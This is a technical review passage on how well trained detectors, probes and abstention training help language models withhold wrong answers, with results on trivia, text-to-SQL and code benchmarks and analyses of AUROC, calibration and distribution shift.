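The most direct recent measurement of what a trained detector gains comes from Terven and colleagues, who compared several ways of deciding which of Qwen3-14B's answers to release. To train their selector, they had Qwen3-14B answer 2,000 trivia questions four times each and graded the answers by exact matching. Training it with three random seeds took under two hours in total on one machine. They tested the methods on 2,000 new questions from TriviaQA and 500 from NQ-Open, with t = 0.65 and t = 0.85. Utility is the average payoff per question under the release rule, so a system that never answers gets 0.

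| | TriviaQA: utility | Coverage | Risk | NQ-Open: utility | Coverage | Risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Threshold stated in the prompt | −0.141 | 79.4% | 42.9% | −0.279 | 57.1% | 74.1% |
| P(True), raw | −0.075 | 71.0% | 35.7% | −0.229 | 50.7% | 70.4% |
| P(True), calibrated | 0.024 | 20.2% | 23.0% | −0.031 | 10.7% | 63.6% |
| Trained selector, calibrated | 0.042 | 30.9% | 14.5% | −0.012 | 9.5% | 43.0% |
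| Never answering | 0 | 0% | – | 0 | 0% | – |

On TriviaQA, replacing calibrated P(True) with the selector raised coverage from 20.2% to 30.9% and cut selective risk from 23.0% to 14.5%. Utility rose by 0.018 (99% confidence interval 0.010 to 0.026), and it rose with every seed. Fitting a curve to P(True) with the same 8,000 labels again did not improve utility, which stayed at 0.024.

Calibrating P(True) with 500 labeled answers raised utility by 0.099, more than five times the further gain from the selector. Before calibration, P(True) was so overconfident that using it was worse than never answering. Raw P(True) released correct answers to about 46% of the questions, so a perfect detector would have achieved a utility of at least 0.114. The selector achieved 0.042, at most 37% of the perfect detector's utility.

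These figures average over two thresholds at which the selector helped in different ways.

| | P(True), calibrated: coverage | Risk | Utility | Selector: coverage | Risk | Utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA, t = 0.65 | 40.2% | 23.0% | 0.048 | 40.9% | 16.2% | 0.077 |
| TriviaQA, t = 0.85 | 0.1% | 0% | 0.000 | 20.9% | 11.3% | 0.008 |
| NQ-Open, t = 0.65 | 21.2% | 63.2% | −0.060 | 14.7% | 45.7% | −0.016 |
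| NQ-Open, t = 0.85 | 0.2% | 100% | −0.002 | 4.3% | 33.8% | −0.008 |

At t = 0.65 on TriviaQA, P(True) and the selector had almost equal coverage, so the difference in risk is a fair measure of better selection. Out of 2,000 questions, P(True) released about 619 right answers and 185 wrong ones, while the selector released about 685 right and 133 wrong.

Nearly all of the increase in average coverage came from t = 0.85. Calibrated P(True) almost never exceeded 0.85, so it released only two answers, both correct. The selector released about 418, of which 47 were wrong. The payoff was small because 88.7% of the selector's released answers were correct, only slightly above the 85% needed to break even. If a correct answer is worth $1.50 and a wrong one costs $8.50, as in the earlier example, the selector earned about 8 cents per question asked.

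### Better ranking but no clear benefit on NQ-Open

On NQ-Open, the selector raised AUROC from 0.648 to 0.787, lowered the Brier score from 0.237 to 0.172, and cut selective risk by about 20 percentage points. Never answering would still have been better, because too many of the released answers were wrong. At t = 0.65, answering is worse than never answering if more than 35% of released answers are wrong, and the selector had 45.7% wrong. At t = 0.85, the limit is 15%, and it had 33.8% wrong.

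Part of the problem is that Terven and colleagues calibrated the selector on TriviaQA and did not refit it for NQ-Open, where the generator is right much less often. Refitting would have made the system answer fewer questions, but might not have made its answers reliable enough. On a subset of 200 NQ-Open questions, raising the threshold from 0.60 to 0.90 cut coverage from 17.0% to 2.2% but lowered risk only from 39.2% to 38.5%. The 38.5% figure comes from only 13 released answers across the three seeds. Still, there is no sign that the highest-scoring answers were much more likely to be correct than the others.

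Some of the measured errors were grading mistakes. One person reviewed 150 responses and could see the reference answers and labels proposed by ChatGPT. Exact matching had marked 62 of these responses as errors, and the reviewer judged 40 of them correct, 19 wrong and 3 unclear. The reviewer agreed with all 64 responses that exact matching had marked correct. Terven and colleagues deliberately sampled different kinds of cases, so these counts do not give an error rate for the whole test, but they suggest the true risks are lower than those in the tables.

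With the reviewed labels, the selector's advantage over P(True) on TriviaQA stayed at 0.018. On NQ-Open, the selector's utility rose from −0.012 to −0.004, with a 95% interval of −0.015 to 0.006, so it is unclear whether the selector was slightly useful or slightly harmful there. Most of the responses still have only exact-match labels.

### Training the generator to abstain

A developer can also train the generator itself to decide when to answer. Terven and colleagues did this with reinforcement learning, using the payoff as the reward. They tried four variants with three seeds each, and the twelve runs took 23.7 hours. The best variant had a utility of 0.009 on TriviaQA, below that of calibrated P(True), and the other three had negative utility. Comparisons between the variants were inconclusive. For example, making the reward depend on the requested threshold raised utility by 0.051 and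 0.075 with two seeds but lowered it by 0.019 with the third.

One difficulty comes from how this kind of training compares responses. The generator writes several responses to a question, and the training signal for response i is its reward minus the average reward of the others:

Aᵢ = Rᵢ − average of the other rewards

The payoff subtracts t from every answer, right or wrong, so t cancels out when every response in the group is an answer. The model can therefore learn the effect of t only from groups that contain both answers and abstentions. In the best variant, raising the threshold in the prompt from 0.65 to 0.85 lowered coverage by only two percentage points. The runs used only 504 questions, so they are weak evidence of what a larger effort could achieve.

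Zhang and colleagues trained on 5,000 to 10,000 questions per dataset and examined why abstention training helps. They split the selective risk at coverage c into three terms:

risk = r₀/c − G_ans − [(1 − c)/c] × G_dis

Here r₀ is the original generator's error rate. G_ans is the net number of wrong answers that training turned into right ones, divided by the number of released answers. G_dis is the share of withheld questions that the original generator answered wrongly.

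In the first section's example, the generator made 40 errors in 100 answers, and the detector withheld 50 answers, including 35 of the errors. The first term is 0.40/0.50 = 0.80, G_ans is 0 and G_dis is 35/50 = 0.70, which gives a risk of 10%. If a trained generator withholds answers to the same questions but also corrects two of the five remaining errors, G_ans rises to 2/50 = 0.04 and the risk falls to 6%, although the model is no better at deciding when to abstain.

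Zhang and colleagues found this pattern in TruthRL, the reinforcement learning method described in the first section. Across three models and three question sets, 84.3% of the questions TruthRL abstained on were ones the original model had answered incorrectly. When the original model abstained on the same number of questions using semantic entropy, the figure was 84.6%. With token probabilities it was 59.5%, so abstention training looks much better at choosing when to abstain if it is compared with a weak score. TruthRL's remaining advantage came from better answers, with an average G_ans of 5.1 percentage points.

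The split is slightly unfair to abstention training. If training turns a correct answer into a wrong one and the model then abstains, the formula counts this as a bad abstention, although the model was right to withhold its new answer. A more direct test by Zhang and colleagues avoids this problem. They trained the same generators for accuracy alone, fitted a probe to each one, and compared its risk with that of each abstention-trained model at the same coverage. Besides TruthRL, they tested R-Tuning, which teaches a model by example to say whether it is sure, and UCPO, a reinforcement learning method that adjusts the value of abstaining during training.

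| Abstention training method | Average coverage | Its risk | Original generator and probe | Accuracy-trained generator and probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R-Tuning | 42.7% | 29.0% | 24.8% | 20.9% |
| TruthRL | 55.8% | 26.9% | 31.5% | 26.0% |
| UCPO | 41.4% | 32.0% | 26.1% | 22.6% |

The accuracy-trained generator with a probe had the lowest average risk in every comparison. Its lead over TruthRL was small, 1.5 percentage points averaged over three versions of TruthRL's reward, and it had the lower risk in 17 of 27 individual comparisons.

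There is still a good case for abstention training. TruthRL clearly beat a probe on the original generator, and it needs no second model or access to hidden states at inference. The separate probe's lead also came entirely from one reasoning model, Qwen3-8B. On the other two models, TruthRL's risk was 0.3 points lower on average. TruthRL did best with Llama-3.1-8B on factual questions from PopQA, where its risk was 27.9% at 43% coverage, compared with 30.8% for the accuracy-trained generator and probe.

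A probe can also be added to a model trained to abstain. Zhang and colleagues fitted one to the answers that TruthRL's version of Qwen3-8B gave when it didn't abstain. At low coverage on two of the three question sets, this combination matched and sometimes beat a probe on the accuracy-trained generator. But the probe can't raise coverage, because the model gives no answer to the questions on which it abstains.

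Penalizing errors during training also matters when the alternative reward encourages guessing. In earlier experiments with Qwen3-14B, Terven and colleagues compared their payoff with a reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 for anything else. Utility on TriviaQA was 0.034 with the payoff and −0.133 with the simpler reward. The model trained on the payoff still showed no advantage over calibrated P(True).

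The main practical weakness is the poor control over coverage noted earlier. Coverage changed greatly only once, dropping abruptly when Zhang and colleagues raised TruthRL's reward for abstaining from −1, the same as for an error, to −0.9. *To Answer or to Abstain* (2026), which studies agents that search for information before answering, reports a more extreme case in which a fixed reward of just 0.05 for refusing led to a model that refused 99.9% of questions.

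Supervised training on examples of refusal worked better in that study. When refusals made up 10% of the examples, the agent refused 10.9% of questions. Its accuracy over all questions fell only from 53.0% to 52.5%, and its accuracy on the questions it answered rose from 53.0% to 59.3%. But when the share of refusals in training was tripled, the refusal rate was still only 10.7%, so the developer still had little control over how often the agent refused.

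### Database queries that run but are wrong

Detectors are especially useful for text-to-SQL systems, which turn a question into a query in the database language SQL. A wrong query usually runs without an error and returns a plausible result. *ErrorLLM* (2026) tested two checks that work by running the query, on queries GPT-4o wrote for BIRD, a benchmark of realistic databases. The checks raised no false alarms, but one found only 2.95% of the wrong queries and the other 6.50%.

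Lee, Chay and colleagues (2024), in *TrustSQL*, give an example from a database about orchestras. The user asked for the average attendance capacity of all the shows, but the database recorded only attendance. GPT-3.5 wrote a query that averaged attendance instead, which returned 1326.4. GPT-4o checked both the question and the query and rejected neither, so the user would have had no reason to doubt the number.

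*TrustSQL* was an early benchmark that scored such systems with penalties. On a question that the database can answer, a system gets 1 point for a correct query, gets 0 for abstaining, and loses c points for a wrong query. On a question that the database can't answer, it gets 1 point for abstaining and loses c points for writing any query. Half of the test questions are unanswerable, so a system that always abstains scores 50%. For answerable questions, the scoring is equivalent to the release rule with t = c/(1 + c). With c = 10, releasing a query raises the expected score only if its chance of being correct is above 91%.

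One of the systems combined a generator, T5-3B, with a learned detector, a 7-billion-parameter model for SQL. Lee, Chay and colleagues trained the detector on T5's queries, each labeled correct or incorrect, and added some unanswerable questions. The results below are for answerable questions in four datasets: ATIS (flights), Advising (university courses), EHRSQL (hospital records) and Spider (many subjects).

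| | Correct queries, before and after detector | Wrong queries, before and after detector | Risk after detector |
|---|---|---|---|
| ATIS | 57.8% → 57.6% | 42.2% → 14.9% | 20.6% |
| Advising | 72.6% → 70.5% | 27.4% → 18.6% | 20.8% |
| EHRSQL | 86.8% → 79.0% | 13.2% → 10.2% | 11.4% |
| Spider | 50.9% → 41.4% | 49.1% → 15.7% | 27.6% |

On ATIS, the detector caught nearly two thirds of the errors and withheld almost no correct queries. On EHRSQL, where the generator was most accurate, it caught less than a quarter of the errors and withheld more correct queries than wrong ones. With c = 10, the detector improved the score on all four datasets, but every score on answerable questions stayed negative because the risk was still above 9%. The models are old, so the exact figures matter less than the finding that a detector can catch many errors and still miss a demanding target.

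*SQLENS* (Gong, Lei and colleagues, 2025) used more specific evidence. In one example, a user asked how many women opened accounts at the Jesenik branch of a bank. The correct answer was 26, but the query returned 0 because it looked for "jesenik" in lower case and for the gender "Female" where the database stores "F". With both filters corrected, it would have returned 23, which is believable but still wrong, because the query also matched client numbers to account numbers.

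The detector combines 14 warning signs, such as a filter that matches no rows, an unnecessary table or a conflict with the documentation. Nine of the signs come from the database and five from a language model. One version of the detector is a classifier trained on correctness labels. Another uses no labels and estimates each sign's reliability from how the signs agree and disagree. Four text-to-SQL systems, all using Claude 3.5 Sonnet, wrote the queries for the BIRD benchmark.

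With DIN-SQL, the least accurate system, the trained classifier caught 74% of the wrong queries, and 86% of the queries it flagged were wrong. Withholding the flagged queries would have cut the error rate from about 61% to 33%, at about 48% coverage. With CHESS, the most accurate system, the classifier caught only 23% of the wrong queries, and withholding those it flagged would have cut the error rate from about 32% to 27%, at 90% coverage. Many of DIN-SQL's errors were easy to spot. For example, 47% of its wrong queries contained a filter that matched no rows, compared with only 11% of CHESS's wrong queries.

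The version without labels caught more errors, including 45% of those from CHESS, but about half of the CHESS queries it flagged were correct. These false alarms are a serious problem for a system that withholds every flagged query. Gong and colleagues designed their method mainly to repair queries, where a false alarm does less harm if the repair leaves the correct query unchanged.

For three of the four systems, the trained classifier had almost the same AUROC as the model's own estimate of the chance that its query was right, between 0.63 and 0.65. But with a threshold of 0.5, the model's own estimate caught only 3% to 5% of the wrong queries, while the classifier caught 23% to 38%. Much of the classifier's apparent advantage in these systems therefore came from the threshold, not from a better ranking.

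Detection can work much better on a narrower part of the task. *Reliable Text-to-SQL with Adaptive Abstention* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2025) used probes while a model was choosing which tables the query needed. Every token of this choice had a label, so the probes could learn to recognize where the model first went wrong. On BIRD, the model chose the right set of tables for 79.7% of questions. When it stopped at every warning from the probes, it answered 68.1% of questions and was right on 98.9% of those. The unanswered questions included some that it would have got right, which made up 12.8% of all questions.

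Even when given exactly the right tables and columns, the 7-billion-parameter model that wrote the final queries answered only 66.2% of questions correctly.

### Learned detectors compared with label-free signals

Whether it is worth collecting labels to train a detector depends on which label-free signal the detector would replace. In Terven and colleagues' results at t = 0.65, replacing calibrated P(True) with a detector reduced risk from 23.0% to 16.2% at nearly equal coverage. But Zhang and colleagues' probe did slightly worse than semantic entropy on the original generators.

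The order reversed once Zhang and colleagues trained the generators for accuracy. The probe's average risk was then lower than semantic entropy's by 1.4 points at TruthRL's coverage, 2.0 at R-Tuning's and 3.0 at UCPO's. Accuracy training often weakened the label-free signals, especially in Llama-3.1-8B, but the probe could adapt because Zhang and colleagues refitted it on new labels.

A label-free signal can also beat a poorly trained detector. For T5 on EHRSQL, Lee, Chay and colleagues tested a filter based on the least confident token in each query. For answerable questions, the filter released 725 correct and 26 wrong queries, while the learned detector released 738 correct and 95 wrong. The filter also released queries for only 65 unanswerable questions, compared with 262 for the learned detector. It still needed some labels to set its threshold, but far fewer than training a detector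 usually requires.

A second model may detect errors that the generator makes confidently. *Cross-Model Disagreement as a Label-Free Correctness Signal* reports an average AUROC of 0.73 on MMLU over 15 pairs of models, compared with 0.60 for the generator's own entropy. Trained detectors in Xiao and colleagues' earlier work reached 0.81 and 0.86 on MMLU, but with different generators, so the comparison is loose. No test compares the two kinds of score at equal coverage.

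The method depends on the second model making different mistakes from the first. When Qwen2.5-7B checked Mistral 7B's answers to trivia questions with a supporting text, AUROC was 0.42, worse than chance. The models were almost equally accurate and probably had similar gaps in their knowledge. Mistral's own entropy reached an AUROC of 0.85 on the same answers.

Comparing the second model's own answer with the first model's can detect errors better than the surprise score, which measures how unlikely the first answer is under the second model. On GSM8K, checking whether the two answers matched gave an average AUROC of 0.90, compared with 0.62 for the surprise score. But the second model has to generate a full solution to every problem, while the surprise score needs only one pass over the existing text.

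Combining models that make different mistakes also helps in text-to-SQL. *What Predicts Correctness in Text-to-SQL?* (2026) found that the best signal was the combined score of judge models from different providers, which had an AUROC of 0.82 and a calibration error of 0.03. It did better than agreement among repeated samples, but it requires several model calls for each query.

### What a higher AUROC implies for abstention

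AUROC gives equal weight to every pair of a right and a wrong answer, but a cautious system releases only the highest-ranked answers. Two detectors with the same AUROC can therefore differ greatly in how useful they are. Suppose a generator gives 100 answers, 50 right and 50 wrong. Detector X gives 20 of the right answers the highest score and the other 80 answers the same lower score. Detector Y gives 20 of the wrong answers the lowest score and the other 80 the same higher score. Both have an AUROC of 0.70.

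At t = 0.85, detector X can release its 20 certain answers, for a utility of 0.20 × 0.15 = 0.03. Detector Y can remove 20 errors, but only 50 of the remaining 80 answers (62.5%) are right. This is well below 85%, so Y does best by withholding everything. If the system had to release most of its answers, Y would be the better detector. At 80% coverage, its risk would be 37.5%, compared with about 47% for X.

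The base rate matters too, and AUROC does not depend on it. If the generator is right with probability p, and a threshold releases a share u of its right answers and a share w of its wrong ones, abstaining below that threshold beats never answering when

u/w > [t/(1 − t)] × [(1 − p)/p]

At t = 0.65, a detector must release right answers at at least 1.9 times the rate of wrong ones to be useful if half of all answers are right, and at least 5.6 times the rate if only a quarter are. At t = 0.85, the ratios are 5.7 and 17. A detector can therefore have the same AUROC on two sets of questions but be useful on only one of them. Calibration can also fail when the base rate changes. If the share of right answers drops from a half to a quarter and the detector separates right from wrong answers as well as before, a score of 0.65 that used to be accurate now means a 38% chance of being right.

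For a fixed set of answers, scores with a higher AUROC generally had a lower (better) area under the risk–coverage curve in all nine of Zhang and colleagues' combinations of model and question set. The relation is much weaker when the generator also changes. Accuracy training reduced the area in 28 of 36 comparisons, even though AUROC fell in many of them. In those cases, the detector became worse at separating right answers from wrong ones, but the generator gave fewer wrong answers.

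## Why detectors miss errors even when the generator stays the same

A detector can reach a high AUROC by recognizing which questions the generator usually gets wrong, even if it can't tell a right answer from a wrong one to the same question. Most evaluations don't separate the two abilities, because they mainly compare answers to different questions. A detector that only recognizes hard questions will miss the generator's occasional errors on easy ones. Detectors also miss errors that the generator makes with full confidence, and errors on questions unlike those in their training data.

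### A detector that ignores the answer

Suppose a generator gives ten answers to each of 100 questions. Nine of the ten are right on each of the 50 easy questions, and one of the ten is right on each of the 50 hard ones. A detector that reads only the question scores every answer 0.9 if the question is easy and 0.1 if it is hard. Its AUROC comes from comparing the score of each of the 500 right answers with the score of each of the 500 wrong ones.

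| Right answer to | Wrong answer to | Pairs | Higher score |
|---|---|---|---|
| an easy question | a hard question | 202,500 | Right answer |
| an easy question | an easy question | 22,500 | Tie |
| a hard question | a hard question | 22,500 | Tie |
| a hard question | an easy question | 2,500 | Wrong answer |

With each tie counted as one half, the AUROC is (202,500 + 22,500)/250,000 = 0.90, and the scores are perfectly calibrated. But only 900 of the 250,000 pairs compare two answers to the same question, and all 900 are ties, so the AUROC within each question is 0.5.

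This detector is still useful for abstention. Releasing only the answers that score 0.9 cuts selective risk from 50% to 10%. But no threshold can reduce the risk further, because the 50 remaining errors have the same score as the 450 correct answers.

A formula in *It's the Problem, Not the Path* (2026) splits the usual, pooled AUROC into its two parts:

pooled AUROC = λ × within-question AUROC + (1 − λ) × between-question AUROC

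Here λ is the share of right–wrong pairs that come from the same question, which is 0.36% in the example. If a detector ranked every question's answers perfectly and all other comparisons stayed the same, the pooled AUROC would rise only from 0.900 to 0.902. With one answer per question, λ is zero, and the pooled AUROC can't show whether the detector used the answer. To find out, the developer has to compare the detector with one that is given only the question.

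Real test sets are just as lopsided. In *Certainty Is Not Just Correctness* (2026), 99.05% of the pairs of one right and one wrong answer came from different questions. A confidence score based on the gap between token logits had an AUROC of 0.801 on those pairs but 0.583 on pairs from the same question. The AUROC over all pairs was 0.799, so the weakness on same-question pairs was not visible in the pooled result. AUROC was lower on same-question pairs in all 60 combinations of model, dataset and score.

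### Six predictors of correct code

Code is useful for studying this problem because tests can label many attempts at the same task. In *Which Signals of Code Correctness Survive Distribution Shift?*, Campos, Klassert and Ulges (2026) had two open-weight models, Qwen3-Coder-30B and gpt-oss-20b, write ten programs for each problem. Each model then judged its own programs by answering "Yes" or "No" in a single token. A program counted as correct if it passed all the benchmark's tests.

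They tried to predict both whether the program was correct and whether the model's verdict on it was correct. These differ, for example, when a model correctly rejects a broken program. The second prediction helps a developer decide when to trust the model and when to run tests or ask a stronger judge. Such a check was needed because the models' balanced accuracy (the average of the share of correct programs they accepted and the share of incorrect ones they rejected) was only 57% to 74%.

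The six predictors were:

- **Confidence**, the probability of "Yes" or of the verdict the model gave, which needs no training.
- **EigenScore**, which measures how much the hidden states of several programs for one problem differ. It needs no labels and gives one score per problem.
- **A probe**, a logistic regression on the hidden state from which the model produces its verdict.
- **LAT**, which takes the differences between the hidden states of passing and failing programs for the same problem, and scores programs along the main direction of those differences.
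- **A value probe**, a logistic regression on a small part of the hidden state that controls the verdict.
- **Counterfactual simulation**, which copies that part into the model's processing of 16 other programs and measures how their verdicts change.

Campos and colleagues trained the predictors on one programming language and tested them on another, using Python, C++ and Java versions of problems from LiveCodeBench, a set of algorithmic challenges. No problem appeared in both training and testing. The table gives pooled AUROC in the training language and then in a new one. It leaves out EigenScore, which can't score individual programs, and LAT's verdict results, because LAT predicts only program correctness.

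| | Qwen3-Coder: program | Qwen3-Coder: verdict | gpt-oss: program | gpt-oss: verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Confidence | 0.76 → 0.76 | 0.64 → 0.64 | 0.70 → 0.69 | 0.54 → 0.54 |
| Probe | 0.88 → 0.79 | 0.76 → 0.67 | 0.86 → 0.69 | 0.77 → 0.67 |
| LAT | 0.81 → 0.80 | – | 0.76 → 0.67 | – |
| Counterfactual simulation | 0.85 → 0.81 | 0.76 → 0.73 | 0.82 → 0.71 | 0.81 → 0.69 |
| Value probe | 0.86 → 0.81 | 0.76 → 0.73 | 0.85 → 0.67 | 0.71 → 0.65 |

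For program correctness in a new language, pooled AUROC was 0.67 to 0.81, but AUROC within a problem was only 0.58 to 0.64 for every method on both models. The trained detectors also lost most of their lead over confidence, whose performance barely changed. Their lead fell to about 0.05 for Qwen3-Coder, and for gpt-oss no trained method was significantly better than confidence.

Some detectors depend little on the program they judge. Campos and colleagues trained a probe on Qwen3-Coder's hidden state at the end of the prompt, before the model had written any code. In the training language, its pooled AUROC was 0.891, against 0.886 for a probe that had seen the finished program. Within a problem, the prompt-only probe scored 0.514 and the other scored 0.553.

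The probe for gpt-oss did use the program. Its AUROC within a problem was 0.772 in the training language, and its pooled AUROC was 0.851, compared with 0.720 for a probe on the prompt alone. In a new language, the within-problem AUROC fell to 0.609, so more than half of its advantage over chance depended on features that did not carry over.

Changing the benchmark affected error detection differently for programs and for verdicts. Campos and colleagues trained detectors on LiveCodeBench and tested them on BigCodeBench, which has practical tasks that call software libraries. For Qwen3-Coder's programs, AUROC was 0.58 to 0.66, close to the 0.59 to 0.69 of methods fitted on BigCodeBench itself. For its verdicts, the trained detectors scored 0.45 to 0.49, slightly worse than chance. One likely reason is that Qwen3-Coder accepted 72% of programs on BigCodeBench, although only 40% passed the tests.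 On LiveCodeBench, it accepted 58%, and 55% passed. A detector that had learned to trust a clear "Yes" on LiveCodeBench would therefore be wrong much more often on BigCodeBench.

Agreement among samples was not a reliable substitute. Campos and colleagues used EigenScore, which measures this agreement, to predict whether at least half of the programs generated for a problem would pass. For Qwen3-Coder on the three-language problems, EigenScore's AUROC was 0.53, while the other methods scored 0.77 to 0.91 in the training language.

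### Probing only what controls the verdict

An ordinary probe can use anything in the hidden state that happened to accompany correct answers during training, including habits of one programming language. The value probe tries to avoid this by reading only the part that determines the model's verdict. To find that part, Campos and colleagues ran the model on two programs, A and B, and replaced part of A's hidden state with the corresponding part of B's:

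new state = h_A + RRᵀ(h_B − h_A)

The matrix R picks out six directions in a space with thousands of dimensions, and only the part of A's state along those directions changes. R was trained so that the model, continuing from the new state, would give B's verdict instead of A's. The training used only programs that the model had judged correctly.

The value probe is a logistic regression on the six numbers Rᵀh. It predicts whether a verdict is right from the distance between its probability of "Yes" and 0.5, so a clear "Yes" and a clear "No" both count as trustworthy. Once R is trained, the probe adds almost no computation. Counterfactual simulation needs 16 more passes through the model for each program and was no more accurate on Qwen3-Coder.

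On Qwen3-Coder's verdicts in new languages, the value probe's average AUROC was 0.04 higher than that of the best method without causal localization. The small number of directions does not explain this gain, because probes on six random directions scored only 0.48 to 0.61. But AUROC within a problem was about 0.62 for all the trained methods, so the gain came mainly from identifying problems that the model judges badly.

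The method gave no significant advantage for gpt-oss or for program correctness. In some later layers of gpt-oss, swapping the six numbers produced the intended verdict 91% to 95% of the time, but a probe on those numbers scored only 0.52 to 0.58 in new languages. Finding what controls a model's verdict is therefore not enough to tell whether the verdict is right.

### Evidence that some detectors do read the answer

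Two other results are more favorable to probes. *Auditing the Judge* (2026) tested three models on mathematics problems at five difficulty levels. In all 15 combinations of model and level, a probe separated right from wrong reasoning better than the model's own judgment did, by 0.02 to 0.19 in AUROC, so its advantage was not limited to easy problems. But problems within a level still differ in difficulty, so the probe could have been ranking them by difficulty there too.

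*Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (2026) ruled out that possibility by comparing a right and a wrong answer to the same question. The models it studied pass text through the same layers several times. A probe scored the right answer higher in 74% of 73 pairs (95% interval 64% to 83%), while a score based on token probabilities and features of the question did so in 52%.

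The probe may have relied on how early an answer stated its conclusion. In a larger set of 237 pairs, the wrong answer usually stated its conclusion earlier than the right one. The probe was correct in 76% of the pairs where this happened, but in only 52% of the others. A text classifier with no access to the hidden states did almost as well as the probe on pairs from the same question. A detector that penalizes early conclusions can catch this generator's usual mistakes and still miss a wrong answer that states its conclusion late.

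### Errors the generator makes with confidence

Wrong answers are hardest to recognize when the generator assigns them probabilities as high as those of its right answers. *The Alignment Paradox* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026) compared five base models with their chat-trained versions on 22,267 factual questions. It counted an answer as confident if the geometric mean of its token probabilities was at least 0.95. The base models gave 38 to 104 confident wrong answers each, and the chat-trained versions gave 560 to 2,061, 10 to 35 times as many. One such answer named Guillermo del Toro as the director of *Star Wars*, with an average token probability of 0.992.

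Confident right answers also became more common, but by much less. In the reported counts, about 3% to 4% of the base models' confident answers were wrong, compared with 11% to 26% for the chat-trained versions. The chat format explains only part of this increase. In a separate test that gave plain prompts to both versions of three models, the chat-trained versions still made 4 to 14 times as many confident errors as the base models.

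Huang and colleagues attribute much of the effect to preference training, which teaches a model to favor one response over another. In a common method, direct preference optimization, the loss depends on a margin Δ, which measures how much training has raised the log-probability of the preferred response relative to the rejected one. The slope of the loss is

−βσ(−βΔ)

where β is a positive constant. The slope shrinks as Δ grows but never reaches zero, so training keeps widening the gap even when the model has no knowledge of which response is true. In one series of Llama-3.1-8B checkpoints, confident errors rose from 63 in the base model to 258 after training on example responses, 621 after preference training and 852 after reinforcement learning.

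Methods that look for uncertainty often miss confident errors. When Huang and colleagues sampled ten more answers to the questions behind such errors, 68.4% of the errors came back unchanged. Semantic entropy had an AUROC of 0.78 on base models but only 0.51 on chat-trained ones. Among confident answers alone, the untrained scores they tested had AUROCs of 0.50 to 0.73. Discarding the most uncertain fifth of the confident answers raised accuracy from 74.6% to 77.7% for Mistral-7B and from 73.8% to 79.3% for Qwen3-8B.

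None of those scores was trained on correctness labels. Huang and colleagues also trained linear probes on 2,000 confident right answers and 2,000 confident wrong ones, and these detected a signal that the untrained scores mostly missed, with an AUROC between 0.73 and 0.82 across layers and three versions of Mistral-7B. Their statement that confident errors show no early warning signal inside the model is based on the words that each layer favors, not on these probes.

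It is unclear what that signal was. Because the models gave only one answer per question, the probes may have recognized obscure subjects, where confident errors were most common, rather than the errors themselves. Such a probe would catch many invented facts about little-known people but could easily miss the mistake about *Star Wars*.

### When users ask different questions

A detector's training questions rarely cover everything users ask. In 2020, Kamath and colleagues measured how much this mismatch hurts a detector, using a small model trained to find answers in Wikipedia passages. Half of their test questions came from the same dataset as the model's training questions, and the other half from a different dataset, such as one about news articles. Their detector used only seven features: the lengths of the passage and the answer, and the model's five highest probabilities.

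| Score | Coverage at 80% accuracy | Coverage at 90% accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Model's own probability | 48.2% | 21.1% |
| Detector trained on familiar questions | 53.7% | 26.7% |
| Detector trained on familiar questions and a third dataset | 56.1% | 29.4% |
| Perfect ranking | 74.9% | 66.6% |

The third dataset helped even though it differed from the unfamiliar half of the test. Both detectors had the same number of training examples, so the improvement came from greater variety. Using the third dataset to train the question-answering model itself gave only 51.8% coverage at 80% accuracy. Even the best detector in the table was far from ranking answers perfectly, especially at 90% accuracy.

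Newer evidence separates the effect on ranking from the effect on probabilities. Paganelli, Civelli and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-lingual Calibration of Pre-Generation Success Probes for Multilingual LLM Routing*, translated 3,000 English mathematics problems into nine other languages. They trained probes to predict a model's success rate from the question alone. For Qwen3-4B, they compared three ways of training on the nine translated languages:

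| Training data | AUROC | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|
| English only | 0.729 | 0.125 |
| Same number of problems, spread over ten languages | 0.741 | 0.043 |
| The language of the test | 0.758 | 0.031 |

The English probe ranked questions in other languages almost as well as probes trained in those languages, but its calibration error was four times as high. One likely reason is that the base rate of correct answers changed. Qwen3-4B solved 71.6% of the problems in English but only 14.5% in Swahili. That drop alone would mean that a score of 0.8, if accurate in English, corresponds to a 21% chance of success in Swahili.

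Rescaling the English probe's scores with one curve for all languages reduced the calibration error only to 0.099, because a single curve can't correct scores that are too high by different amounts in different languages. The remaining error also affects decisions. When Paganelli and colleagues used such probes to choose which of eight model configurations should answer each question, the success rate was 80.8% with English probes, 85.0% after rescaling and 86.6% with probes trained on all ten languages.

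The detectors in these tests ranked questions, and the translated problems were the same in every language. Rankings can get much worse when the subject matter changes. Kazei (2026), in *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models*, compared probes that read the model's hidden state before it answered with classifiers that used only features of the question's text. On PopQA, the probe was 24.9 percentage points more accurate than the best text classifier for Llama 3.2 3B, but only 4.4 points more accurate for Qwen3-1.7B. When Kazei applied the probes to another dataset without retraining, Llama's probe kept about 81% of its advantage over always guessing the more common label, while the advantage of Qwen's probe collapsed.

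Model size does not explain the difference, since the margin for the larger Qwen3-4B was only 5.8 points. Kazei suggests that Llama's training may matter, because it included a stage that taught the model to refuse questions it tended to get wrong. If a text classifier could have matched a detector's good result on one set of questions, that result is weak evidence that the detector will do well on the next set.

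### Which errors more labels can prevent

Yang and colleagues' split of the Brier score applies to any detector if we replace the success rate with q, the true chance that an answer is right given everything the detector can see. More labels can bring the detector's score closer to q, but they can't reduce the other part of the error, the average of q(1 − q), which depends on the detector's input. In the example at the start of this section, every answer to an easy question has q = 0.9 for a detector that sees only the question, so more labels would not help it find the errors among those answers.

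The right remedy for poor calibration on new kinds of question is labels that cover those kinds. Paganelli and colleagues removed most of the excess calibration error by spreading their labels over ten languages, without collecting more. Labels can also help when the answer contains evidence that the detector has not learned to use. The probe for gpt-oss shows that such evidence can exist. Labeled programs in the new language might restore the performance the probe lost there, although Campos and colleagues did not test this.

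Detecting other errors requires new information. Terven and colleagues' selector may have reached this limit on NQ-Open, where raising the threshold barely reduced the risk. For code, the developer can get new information by running tests. In the earlier example, a program had a 60% chance of being correct, and 90% of correct programs and 5% of wrong ones passed the tests. Before the tests, q(1 − q) is 0.24. Afterward, q is 0.96 if the program passes and 0.14 if it fails, and the average of q(1 − q) falls to 0.07.

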